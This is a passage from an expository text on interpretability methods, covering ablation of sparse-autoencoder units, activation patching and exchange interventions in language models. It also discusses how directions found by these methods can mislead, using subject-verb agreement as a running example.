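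A graded dose removes only a fraction $\lambda$ of the unit, giving $h - \lambda z_i d_i$. In the example with plural subjects, removing a fraction $\lambda$ of the feature's value gives a logit difference of

$$2 \cdot 4(1-\lambda) - 6 = 2 - 8\lambda$$

At $\lambda = 1/4$ the value is 3 and the model has no preference. At $\lambda = 1/2$ the value is 2, the same as for a singular subject. Values below 2 are outside the feature's normal range, so an effect that appears only there would be poor evidence about how the model processes ordinary sentences.

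A component that every task depends on can pass tests with both matched controls and graded doses. Li and Subramani checked for this with tasks ranging from two-digit addition to science exam questions, in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they estimated how much every attention head and MLP affected the answer, and kept those that were in the top tenth for at least half of the examples. Zeroing these components reduced accuracy more than zeroing random sets of the same size and composition, and the extra loss averaged 56% of the model's original accuracy.

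But ablating the components found for one task hurt performance on another task nearly as much as ablating that task's own components. The difference averaged only 0.7 percentage points, though a second way of estimating the effects gave 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sets for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Random sets would usually miss some of these, which explains how ablating the found components could do so much more damage than ablating the matched control.

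Single neurons did much better on this test. Ablating a task's own neurons lowered the score on that task by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's neurons did. SAE units, which Li and Subramani tried only in Gemma-2-2B, were about as specific as neurons. The main results also held under mean ablation, where the gaps were 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons. The choice of replacement value therefore seems to matter more for the absolute size of an effect than for comparisons like these.

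### Units for a single word

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied single-token features, which are units that respond to one word and its close variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". They screened 3.9 million units in six models for these rare features and ablated only them. Wherever a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution and measured the change in its word's logit.

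The logit fell significantly more than under control ablations in 178 of 208 layer conditions, where a condition is one layer of one model with one family of SAEs:

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in the word's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 |
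| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 |

Most of the typical effects are tiny. A drop of 0.0024 lowers a word's odds against any other word by about 0.25%, compared with 31% for the median unit in Llama-3.1-8B. Self-repair can make effects small, so small effects don't prove that the model makes little use of these units. But they are only weak evidence that it uses them heavily, however many layers reach significance.

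The controls also leave some doubt. Cho and colleagues matched them for how strongly they activate, but apparently not for how often. The controls' median effects were between 0 and −0.0012, as we would expect if many of them were inactive at the positions tested.

They also selected units whose direction $d_i$ points towards the word's own embedding, the starting vector that the model looks up for it. Subtracting such a vector might lower the word's logit whether or not the unit has any special role. To test this, they compared the units with the most similarly aligned units that were not single-token features. The single-token features still had significantly larger effects in eight of the nine layers tested. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, however, the average drop was 1.91 for single-token features and 1.32 for the controls, so much of the effect there may come from alignment alone.

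It is also unclear how much this logit matters to the model's predictions. An early-layer unit for "triangle" is active when "triangle" has just appeared, and the next word is rarely "triangle" again, so a lower logit for "triangle" need not make the prediction worse.

The effect of ablation varied a lot between SAE families. In the two Llama-based models, the word kept roughly its rank among the candidates at the same layer for 96–98% of LlamaScope units, compared with 62–71% of GemmaScope units in the two Gemma-2 models. Cho and colleagues call the LlamaScope units "locally redundant". Yet LlamaScope also had by far the largest median logit drop in the table, so the same units can look redundant when measured by rank but important when measured by logit. The two families were also tested on different models, so the SAEs may not account for all of the difference.

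Comparisons within one model are more informative. The GemmaScope and BatchTopK dictionaries both have a unit for "al", as in "et al.", in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B. Removing that unit lowers the logit by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. In layer 1, the average drop was 0.152 with an SAE that allows 25 active units at a time and 0.036 with one that allows 100. Cho and colleagues call this a dose-response analysis, but the dose is the number of active units, not the fraction of a unit removed. The model is the same each time, so the size of the effect partly reflects how a dictionary divides the activation among its units.

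### Units that are active on every prompt

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They gave Gemma-2-2B four tasks: repeating the word that had followed an earlier sequence, assigning labels to groups of words, applying rules about made-up categories, and translating single words. For each task and each of three SAE architectures, they selected the layer 12 units that were active on at least 90% of the prompts. These sets contained 4 to 78 units.

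They zeroed each selected set of features at the last token of the prompt and kept the reconstruction error. For comparison, they ran 20 ablations of random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the features activated. They used only prompts that the intact model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

The targeted ablation lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and architecture, each time by more than the average control did. The smallest drop was 4.3 percentage points, for repeating words with one architecture, compared with 1.7 points for the controls. The largest was 82.1 points, for the made-up rules with another architecture. Removing nine targeted units reduced labelling accuracy to 18.4%, while removing random sets of nine left it at 93.6% on average. This test gives much stronger evidence of dependence than the single-token results, because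 it measures correct answers and its controls also match frequency.

The ablation result concerns whole sets of units, so it does not show that any single unit is necessary. Some units are also shared between tasks. In one architecture, four of the five units for repeating words were also among the nine for labelling.

The choice of zero matters here because the selected units are active on nearly every prompt, so whether they are active gives little information about which answer is right. In this respect they resemble the constant part of the feature in the agreement example. Zero ablation tests whether the model relies on the units being active at all. Mean ablation would test whether it relies on how their strength varies from prompt to prompt, and might do much less damage.

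### A matching unit that never becomes active

Researchers often say that an SAE has recovered a known feature if one of its units has nearly the same direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, checked such matches in a small artificial network that compresses 32 features into 8 numbers and represents 22 of them well. Bal built the network's inputs, so the true features were known. A feature counted as recovered if the absolute cosine between its direction and a unit's was at least 0.90.

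A well-trained SAE recovered all 22 features, but two of the matching units never became active when their feature was present, so ablating them had no effect. In a deliberately poor SAE, the same was true for the units matching 3 of the 18 recovered features. The figure of up to 77% in Bal's abstract comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of the 22 best-matching units were inert, but only one of those 17 had met the criterion for recovery.

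One of the two failures in the well-trained SAE occurred because the network had stored features 1 and 8 in almost exactly opposite directions, and the SAE had only one unit for both. Apart from its sign, that unit's direction matches both features with a cosine above 0.999, but the unit activates for feature 1 and never for feature 8. The other failure involved a similar pair.

The network represents feature 8 and reproduces it in its output, but a researcher who ablated the matched unit might conclude that the network does not use the feature. Projecting out the direction itself, instead of zeroing the unit, would have removed the feature. Bal could also steer with the inert unit by adding its direction with the sign reversed, which raised the output for feature 8 about 310 times as much as it changed the average other output. The failed ablation therefore reveals a gap in the dictionary.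 Checking whether the unit is ever active when the feature is present would have exposed this gap before any ablation.

Bal also tested GPT-2 small, with 83 hand-written concepts and a lower criterion of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a matching unit, and one of those units was inert. Seven units are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

### The same ablation with another dictionary

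If a unit belongs to the model and not just to one dictionary, removing its counterpart in a second dictionary should have the same effect. Li tested this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), using DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs that differed only in their random seed and matched their units by direction. Li then removed a unit, separately removed its match, and compared the two changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

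The three settings had 2,560 pairs each, of which 12%, 41% and 70% passed. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, or when Li shuffled the matches, so the passes are not accidental. But a similar direction is not enough to pass, since 208 of 512 close matches failed in the setting with the lowest pass rate.

The contributions that two units make at the SAE's own layer show how this can happen. Let $c$ be the cosine between their directions, $\rho$ the cosine between their strengths across all parts of the images, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. The squared difference between their contributions, relative to the first, is

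$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

When the units have identical directions and equal overall strength, $c$ and $r$ are both 1. If $\rho$ is 0.8, the result is still 0.4, well above the limit of 0.25, because the units are active in somewhat different places. Calculating this quantity was enough to predict nearly all the outcomes without running the later layers.

Replacing the match with a weighted sum of all the units in the second SAE raised the number of passing pairs only slightly, from 1,790 to 1,852 in the best setting. The shares may differ for language models, but Paulo and Belrose found low overlap between dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, which gives little reason to expect higher shares there. A researcher should repeat an ablation with at least one other dictionary before attributing the result to the model.

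### Dependence and necessity

Cho and colleagues write that their ablations confirm necessity, and others use the word in the same way. A positive result supports the narrower claim that the model's output depends on the state for the inputs tested, relative to the replacement used. Necessity in general would mean that the model could not produce the behaviour without the information in the state, whatever the replacement or prompt.

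A single ablation can more easily count against a feature's necessity than establish it. If replacing the feature's value with a constant leaves the behaviour intact on a set of prompts, the model did not need the feature to vary on those prompts. But when the replacement destroys the behaviour, a different constant might have preserved it. For example, if a feature always had the value 3, setting it to zero would ruin agreement, but setting it to its mean would change nothing. Optimal ablation comes closer to testing necessity because it searches for the least harmful constant, though its result still applies only to the prompts used in the search.

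Li and Subramani found that ablation can lead to opposite conclusions on the same task, depending on which units are removed. In Gemma-2-2B, 256 SAE units recurred across at least half of the prompts like the one about Mary and John. Removing all 256 left accuracy at 100%. But when they removed the units that mattered most on each prompt, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats, which means its probability fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared units encode the sentence template, and that the units that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt. The second ablation removed far more units, roughly 1,000 to 3,000 per prompt, so some of the damage may be due to the number removed.

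An ablation also does not show what information the model uses a feature for. In the agreement example, setting $v$ to 3 leaves the model favoring neither verb form, and it would do so whether $v$ carries the subject's number or something else that accompanies it in the test sentences. Hoang and colleagues removed each of their 239 selected units and checked whether the scores of possible next words changed in a consistent way. Removing a unit shifted the scores in the same direction from one prompt to the next for only three of the units.

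## Exchanging a feature between inputs: what the feature is used as

In the agreement example, setting $v$ to its average left the model with no preference between "are" and "is". Copying $v$ from a singular sentence instead makes the model write "is" after a plural subject, as confidently as it normally does after a singular one. Many kinds of damage could erase a preference, but far fewer would replace it with the opposite preference at its usual strength.

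A prediction about which of two verbs the model will produce can still easily come true by luck, since any disturbance that favours "is" would look like a success. Exchanging the feature in both directions guards against this, because a general push towards "is" can't also make singular sentences produce "are". A prediction with many possible wrong answers is better still, because it is less likely to come true by chance.

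### Two prompts and three runs

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, explains activation patching with two prompts about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the saved one, and let the rest of the computation run as usual.

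If the output moves towards "Paris", the copied activation was enough to produce that answer in this context. Researchers repeat the copying at different layers and positions to find where it has this effect.

They often report the share of the difference between the two unedited runs that the patch recovers:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

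The clean prompt shows the behaviour being studied, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Suppose the logit difference between "are" and "is" is $+2$ for "The keys near the cabinet" (clean) and $-2$ for "The key near the cabinet" (corrupted). If copying the activation at "keys" into the corrupted run raises the difference to $+1$, recovery is $(1+2)/(2+2) = 0.75$. A patch with no effect scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean result scores 1.

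Some researchers instead count how often the answer flips. This measure counts a patched value of $+1$ as a complete success and $-0.1$ as a failure, even though $-0.1$ is a recovery of 0.475. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports both measures and prefers the one based on logits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that probabilities are also risky because they exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide effects elsewhere.

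### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run is called denoising, and copying a corrupted activation into the clean run is called noising. The two can produce effects of different sizes for the same activation. Suppose that denoising at "keys" raises the logit difference by 3 of the 4 units that separate the prompts, but noising there lowers it by only 2, from $+2$ to 0. This can happen if another part of the model supplies some of the same information, so that less is lost when the activation is corrupted.

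Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two estimates differ by an interaction term, which measures how far a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model:

$$\text{INT} = \text{clean} - \text{denoised} - \text{noised} + \text{corrupted} = 2 - 1 - 0 - 2 = -1$$

The noising effect is the denoising effect plus this interaction term, which here gives $3 - 1 = 2$. The interaction can be large. In the task about Mary and John, one attention head of GPT-2 small contributes much to producing the right name. Its denoising effect was 2.575, the largest of any head, but an interaction of $-2.281$ reduced its noising effect to 0.294. Noising, the more common method, would rank this head twelfth.

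They also show what controls the size of the interaction. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the difference in everything that bypasses the component, and $\kappa$ the largest curvature of the later computation between the runs. Then

$$|\text{INT}| \le \kappa\, \|\delta_M\|\, \|\delta_B\|$$

As the activations of six heads moved gradually from clean to corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. Prompts that differ only in one singular or plural word are close together, and the two methods ranked attention heads almost identically for these pairs (a rank correlation of 0.996). For the task with names, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names. It fell to 0.509 when the corrupted prompt no longer repeated a name, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

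Similar prompts are therefore safer, but they can also hide components. For example, some heads detect repeated names, and noising reveals them only if the corrupted prompt has no repeated name.

Even for singular and plural, effects can differ in size when the rankings are similar. Solinsky and Pakhomov used a version of the recovery score on sentences like "The dogs that the woman sees". In Pythia-70m, giving the strongest number feature its singular value in plural sentences moved the verb preference 64% of the way to the singular result. Giving it its plural value in singular sentences moved the preference only 21% of the way to the plural result. Over the eight number features they list for these sentences, the plural-to-singular effects add up to 360% and the singular-to-plural effects to 79%. We would expect this if the model favours a plural verb only when several plural features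 are present together, so that removing any one of them has a large effect and adding one has little. Their score also penalises edits that change which verbs the model favours, which may account for part of the gap. In Llama-3.1-8B the asymmetry was reversed, with the main feature scoring 46% from plural to singular and 69% from singular to plural.

### A direction chosen by training

Patching a whole activation copies every feature that differs between the two prompts. To copy only the subject's number, a researcher can exchange the activation's value along one direction. Let $a$ be a direction of length one, $b$ the activation in the run being edited and $s$ the activation in the other run. The new activation is

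$$h' = b + (a \cdot s - a \cdot b)\,a$$

The edit changes only the activation's component along $a$. If plural subjects have the value 4 along $a$ and singular subjects have the value 2, the edit subtracts $2a$ from the activation at "keys".

Distributed alignment search trains $a$, or several such directions, while keeping the model's weights fixed. It adjusts $a$ until exchanging along it produces the answers that the researcher's hypothesis predicts. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trains a separate exchange for every layer and word position, so that researchers can compare where the feature can be controlled. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) defines as the share of exchanges after which the model's output matches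 the prediction.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) uses how well an exchange can be learned at a given place in the model as evidence that a grammatical dependency is located there. But the search selects a direction that makes the exchange succeed, so success on the training sentences proves little. The direction may work only for the words it was fitted to, or through a route that the model does not normally use. Testing on new sentences can expose the first problem but not necessarily the second.

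The search for a direction to exchange can also fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to exchange the carry in written addition, in two versions of a model with different post-training. A successful exchange should change exactly one digit of the answer, to a value known in advance. On new problems this happened 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. The rates were about as low on the problems used to choose the exchange (3.1% and 9.4%), so the search had failed to find a good direction even for those problems, rather than finding one that didn't generalise. The models may still use the carry in a form that one exchange at one layer cannot change.

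### Relative clauses in BERT

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, ran an early test in which the edited feature, whether a word is inside a relative clause, should affect the verb's number. In "The skater the officers love [blank] happy", the blank is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so the verb should be "is", to agree with "skater". If BERT represented the blank as inside the clause, it should choose "are", to agree with "officers".

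They trained classifiers to distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them, which gave eight directions. The training sentences were all in the past tense so that the directions would not pick up the verb's number. They then reversed the activation's components along these directions wherever the components indicated "outside", and multiplied the result by four, without copying values from another sentence.

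This raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect at layer 7. Pushing the activation further towards "outside" lowered the probability by at most 2 points, but it was only 8% to begin with. As predicted, neither edit had a significant effect when both nouns had the same number, or when the sentence had no relative clause. If the edits had disturbed agreement in general, they would probably have affected those sentences too. Random sets of eight directions did not produce this pattern.

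Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less well, so BERT's representation of clause boundaries is at least partly general. A probe could detect the boundaries in every layer, but edits had the predicted effect only in the middle layers. One weakness is that scaling the edits by a factor of four may produce values outside the normal range, although Ravfogel and colleagues report similar trends at other strengths.

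### A made-up Othello board

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested a feature that predicts a whole set of answers. The model was Othello-GPT, which has 25 million parameters and learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

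Probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that this was not enough to show that the model itself represented the board, because a probe that had learned the rules during its own training could have worked out the board from a record of the moves. The experimenters therefore edited the activations until the probe's output was a board that differed in one square, and found that the model's predicted moves now matched the edited board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the model to a crow that calls out legal moves. Someone rearranges the position while the crow is away, and when it returns it calls out a move that is legal only in the new position.

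*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes a simpler edit, which adds a vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at every layer. These labels are relative to the player about to move. "Mine" means the black discs on black's turn and the white discs on white's, so a researcher who tested only black's turns could not tell whether the model represents "mine" or "black".

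### One axis for number in six models

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, tested number agreement in six language models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion. Schiffman looked for directions along which activations vary a lot and which also strongly affect whether the model predicts a singular verb ("is" or "was") or a plural one ("are" or "were"). In the late layers of every model, a single such direction stood out at the last token.

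Schiffman measured agreement as the probability that a model prefers plural verbs more strongly after a plural prompt than after a singular one, so guessing would score 0.5. Deleting everything except the axis still left a score of at least 0.91 in every model, while deleting only the axis left a score of at most 0.25. Losing the subject's grammatical number should by itself only reduce the model to guessing. The much lower score suggests that the rest of the activation pushes the model toward the wrong verb, perhaps because it encodes the number of a distracting noun.

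Reversing the activation along the axis lowered the score to at most 0.10. For "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75. The logit difference changed from about 2.1 in favor of "is" to about 4.3 in favor of "are". Because the new difference is twice as large, the reversal may have a stronger effect than a real plural subject would. Copying the value from a real plural sentence would avoid this.

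When Schiffman applied the edit throughout longer texts, the models also made mistakes with verbs that had not been used to find the axis, such as "has" and "have". Schiffman concludes that the axis carries grammatical number in general, not a rule about a few verbs.

### Is the subject plural, or is the next verb "are"?

These results are also compatible with a narrower label for the axis, "the next verb is plural" instead of "the subject is plural". In most sentences a plural subject takes a plural verb, so both labels predict the same effect on the verb. One of Schiffman's edited texts, by GPT-2 Medium, contains the words "that all men is created equal, that they is endowed". The verbs have become singular but the pronoun is still "they", as we would expect if the axis controlled only verbs. This is weak evidence, because the sentence is from the Declaration of Independence and the model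 may have memorised the pronoun.

To separate the labels, a researcher needs cases in which they make different predictions. English has several:

| Exchange | If the state means "the subject is plural" | If it means "the next verb is 'are'" |
|---|---|---|
| From "you", said to one person, into a sentence about "the guard" | The verb stays "is" | The verb becomes "are" |
| From "the guards" into "The guard hurt" | "themselves" becomes more likely | No change |
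| From "you", said to one person, into "You hurt", said to several | "yourself" becomes more likely | No change |
| From "the keys" into a sentence about "the key", with a pronoun later on | "they" becomes more likely than "it" | No change |

The reflexive pronouns are useful because, as *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (2020) notes, they must agree in number with the noun they refer to, and "hurt" in the past tense has only one form. The test with "you" is harder to interpret because, as *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) points out, the verb form that linguists loosely call plural is also used with "I" and "you", as in "I know". If the exchange from "you" produced "are", the state could mean either "the next verb is 'are'" or "the subject is anything other than third-person singular".

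Some evidence supports a broad label. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, located the units that respond most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. Agreement between subject and verb, between a pronoun and its noun, and between a determiner and its noun ("these keys") involved overlapping units. A label that mentions only verbs would not predict this overlap. But the shared units might carry out agreement without encoding grammatical number, so the exchanges in the table would still be worth doing.

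The right label may also depend on the position. The state at "keys" could mark a plural noun, while the state at "cabinet" could indicate that a plural verb should follow. Solinsky and Pakhomov found features of both kinds in Pythia-70m and measured a link between two of them. When they set a plural-noun feature at the subject to its singular value, a plural-verb feature at the last token moved, on average, 75% of the way to its own singular value. This is direct evidence of how a later part of the model uses the information.

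Solinsky and Pakhomov also found a feature whose effect suggested the wrong label. Adding it at the last token of sentences like "The man that the dog sees" reliably made the model prefer plural verbs, so it looked like a feature for agreement with the main subject. In unedited sentences, however, its strength varied with the number of the noun inside the clause ("dog"), not the number of the main subject ("man"). They concluded that the model does not use the feature for agreement across this kind of clause. They now require a feature to take clearly different values on unedited singular and plural inputs before they accept a label based on its effect.

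### Sensitivity, specificity and invariance of an effect

*Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing such labels systematically by applying the criteria of sensitivity, specificity and invariance to how behaviour depends on neural activity, as well as to how the activity depends on the stimulus.

In the agreement example, the effect is sensitive if changing the value along the number direction changes the preferred verb. It is specific to number if this still happens when everything else that could explain the change is held fixed. It is invariant if other changes to the state don't affect the preferred verb. A researcher could test invariance by replacing the activation at "keys" with the one at "lamps" from a matching sentence. Most of the activation would change, but the preferred verb should still be "are".

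In neuroscience, the test of specificity relies on variation that the stimulus does not cause. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment in which the uncertainty researchers decoded from a monkey's visual cortex helped explain the monkey's decisions even when the image was the same. A language model lacks this variation because, apart from tiny numerical differences, it computes the same activations every time it reads the same prompt. Researchers can create the variation by patching, which lets them keep the prompt fixed and change only the model's internal state.

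The copied value may still contain information besides the feature, a problem that Harding's conditions also face. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, address this by editing the text instead. For example, to change the gender of a Spanish noun, they turn "el programador talentoso" into "la programadora talentosa", which also changes the article and the adjective. Pairs like this break accidental links between gender and the topic of a sentence. Probes that had predicted gender from whole-sentence activations with over 90% accuracy were only about 60% accurate on data that included the altered sentences. Such pairs would also be good sources for an exchange, because their activations would differ little except in the property being tested and its consequences.

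### When the state is wrong about the input

If a state represents the subject's number, it should be able to misrepresent it, and the model should then act on the mistake. Suppose a model reads "The key near the cabinets" and the state has its plural value. If the model writes "are", its output has followed the state rather than the sentence, and if it writes "is", something else determined the verb. Every successful exchange creates such a mismatch, but mistakes the model makes unaided are better evidence, because no edit has put the model in an unusual condition.

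Ravfogel and colleagues studied such mistakes by selecting sentences in which BERT, before any edit, had given the wrong verb the higher probability. They then pushed the state at the blank towards "outside the relative clause", which was correct. The probability of the wrong verb fell by up to 16 percentage points. So some of the mistakes seem to have come from a state that wrongly encoded the blank as inside the clause, as Harding's test for misrepresentation requires.

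One might object that nothing about a text predictor makes any of its states wrong. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, illustrates this with someone who sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse. As in the disjunction problem, their state could mean "horse, or cow at night", in which case it would not be mistaken. When a language model writes that the earth is flat, we call this false by our own standards, but for the model it may simply be a good prediction of the text.

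The dialogue replies, as Goldstein and Levinstein do, that training provides the standard, much as natural selection does for animals. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention the philosopher Fred Dretske's related view that a state represents whatever it indicated by the end of the learning period. This allows for later mistakes. But if the state already responded to sentences like "The key near the cabinets" during training, Dretske's rule gives no reason to say that it represents "plural subject" rather than "plural subject, or singular subject near a plural noun".

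A reader commenting on the dialogue suggests a more practical standard, based on the predictions that follow from the state. Someone who takes the cow for a horse expects to see a horse when they shine a torch on it, and is wrong. If they instead think a horse and a cow are equally likely, the right description of their state was "horse, or cow at night".

This standard suits language models because the text shows whether a prediction was good. Suppose a model's state is plural after "The key near the cabinets". If the model then assigns high probability to "are", "they" and "themselves", it is treating the subject as plural and will usually be wrong. If it only raises the probability of "are" to match how often people make this slip, its state is an accurate guide to what people write. Othello is a clearer case, since a state that misplaces a disc leads the model to predict illegal moves.

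### Reading both sides of a label from the weights

Exchanges test a label on particular prompts. Liu and Deng derive labels for SAE units from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. For unit $i$ and token $t$ they compute two scores:

$$\text{recognises}_{i}(t) = w_i \cdot E_t, \qquad \text{predicts}_{i}(t) = \text{norm}(d_i) \cdot U_t$$

Here $w_i$ is the unit's encoder weights, $E_t$ is the token's starting vector, $d_i$ is the vector that the unit adds to the residual stream, $U_t$ is the part of the output matrix that scores the token, and "norm" is the model's final rescaling step. The first score is high for tokens that tend to activate the unit, and the second is high for tokens that the unit makes more likely. If "keys" and "lamps" activated a unit that made "are" and "have" more likely, both "plural noun" and "plural verb next" would be correct labels, the first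 for the unit's input and the second for its output.

Most units have no such simple label on the output side. In two Gemma-2 models, only about a quarter of the units predicted a coherent group of related tokens. Liu and Deng tested such units by removing them on the prompts where they were most active, 100 per layer, in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The median change in the logit of the unit's top token was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other units of matched size. As with the single-token features that Cho and colleagues removed, some of this difference may come from alignment alone, because Liu and Deng chose units whose vectors point towards certain tokens. The experiment confirms that the weights predict this direct effect, but the units may have larger effects of other kinds.

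Liu and Deng also calculate how a unit affects attention in the next layer, either by changing which positions its own position attends to or by changing how much later positions attend to it. These calculations leave out what an attention head copies from the positions it attends to. A unit at "keys" could be essential for agreement because it supplies the plural that a head copies to the verb, yet have no recognisable output tokens and no effect on where any head attends.

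## Interventions that succeed by a route the model does not normally take

An exchange can produce the predicted verb by a route the model does not normally take. Inferring use from an edit's effect assumes that the edit leaves the model in a state it could have reached by itself. Many edits break this assumption, and the output can still look exactly right.

### A direction that passes every test

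Suppose that one component of a network holds two numbers, $u$ and $d$. The first records the subject's grammatical number, so $u = s$, with $s = 1$ for plural and $s = -1$ for singular, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read $d$, but it is 0 on every ordinary sentence. The information that the network really uses, $a = s$, reaches the verb by a route that bypasses this component:

$$\text{logit}(\text{are}) - \text{logit}(\text{is}) = 2a + 4d$$

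On ordinary sentences the difference is $+2$ for plural subjects and $-2$ for singular ones, and the component contributes nothing to it.

A researcher now exchanges the component's value along the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, from a plural run into a singular one. The component is $(1,0)$ in the plural run and $(-1,0)$ in the singular run, so its values along $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$. The edit adds the difference, $\sqrt{2}$, times $v$:

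$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The logit difference rises from $-2$ to $+2$, exactly as it would with a real plural subject. The whole effect comes through $d$, which was 0 in both runs. The exchange took a difference that existed only in $u$, which no later component reads, and wrote half of it into $d$.

Like the exchange, three other methods wrongly suggest that the network uses $v$. A probe along $v$ reads the subject's number perfectly. Projecting out $v$ leaves $(s/2, -s/2)$, which makes the logit difference $2s - 2s = 0$, so the network loses its preference as if the researcher had removed the feature it uses. Adding $\sqrt{2}\,v$ to a singular sentence makes the network write "are". Combining methods gives little protection against this error if they all act along the same direction.

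Exchanging other parts of the component reveals the problem:

| What the researcher exchanges | Component afterwards | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ alone | $(1, 0)$ | −2 |
| $d$ alone | $(-1, 0)$ | −2 |
| The whole component | $(1, 0)$ | −2 |
| The direction $v$ | $(0, 1)$ | +2 |

Part of the activation has an effect that the whole activation does not have. The last row is also the only one where the component takes a value that no ordinary sentence produces.

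*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* by Makelov, Lange and Nanda builds a network of this kind. A search for the most effective direction, such as distributed alignment search, would probably find $v$. An exchange along a direction at angle $\theta$ to the $u$ axis changes $d$ by $2\cos\theta\sin\theta = \sin 2\theta$, which is greatest at 45 degrees.

### A layer of GPT-2 small and a dispute about it

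Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. Completing these sentences requires information about whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream and that heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but contributes little to the task. It converts an internal activation of 3,072 numbers into an output of 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation, which correspond to $u$, cannot affect anything later.

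The experimenters trained one direction inside this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then measured how much of the preference for the right name each exchange removed. A removal of 100% means that the average preference is gone, and a higher figure means that the average preference is now for the wrong name.

| What they exchanged | Inside the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
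| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the relevant later components cannot read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a component that the model cannot read, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. The experimenters even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

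They expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP receives the feature as part of its input, so part of its activation will vary with the feature, and changing the activation along some direction can produce the required change in the stream. They recommend intervening on the residual stream instead, where no earlier component can bypass the edit at that position.

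Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that these directions will be common in MLP layers, but dispute the word "illusion" and the strength of the experimental evidence. The MLP exchange changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 70% in the residual stream. They got about the same MLP rate and regard it as a failure to find anything. They also criticise a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because it trained a separate direction for each pair of prompts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model give the other prompt's answer.

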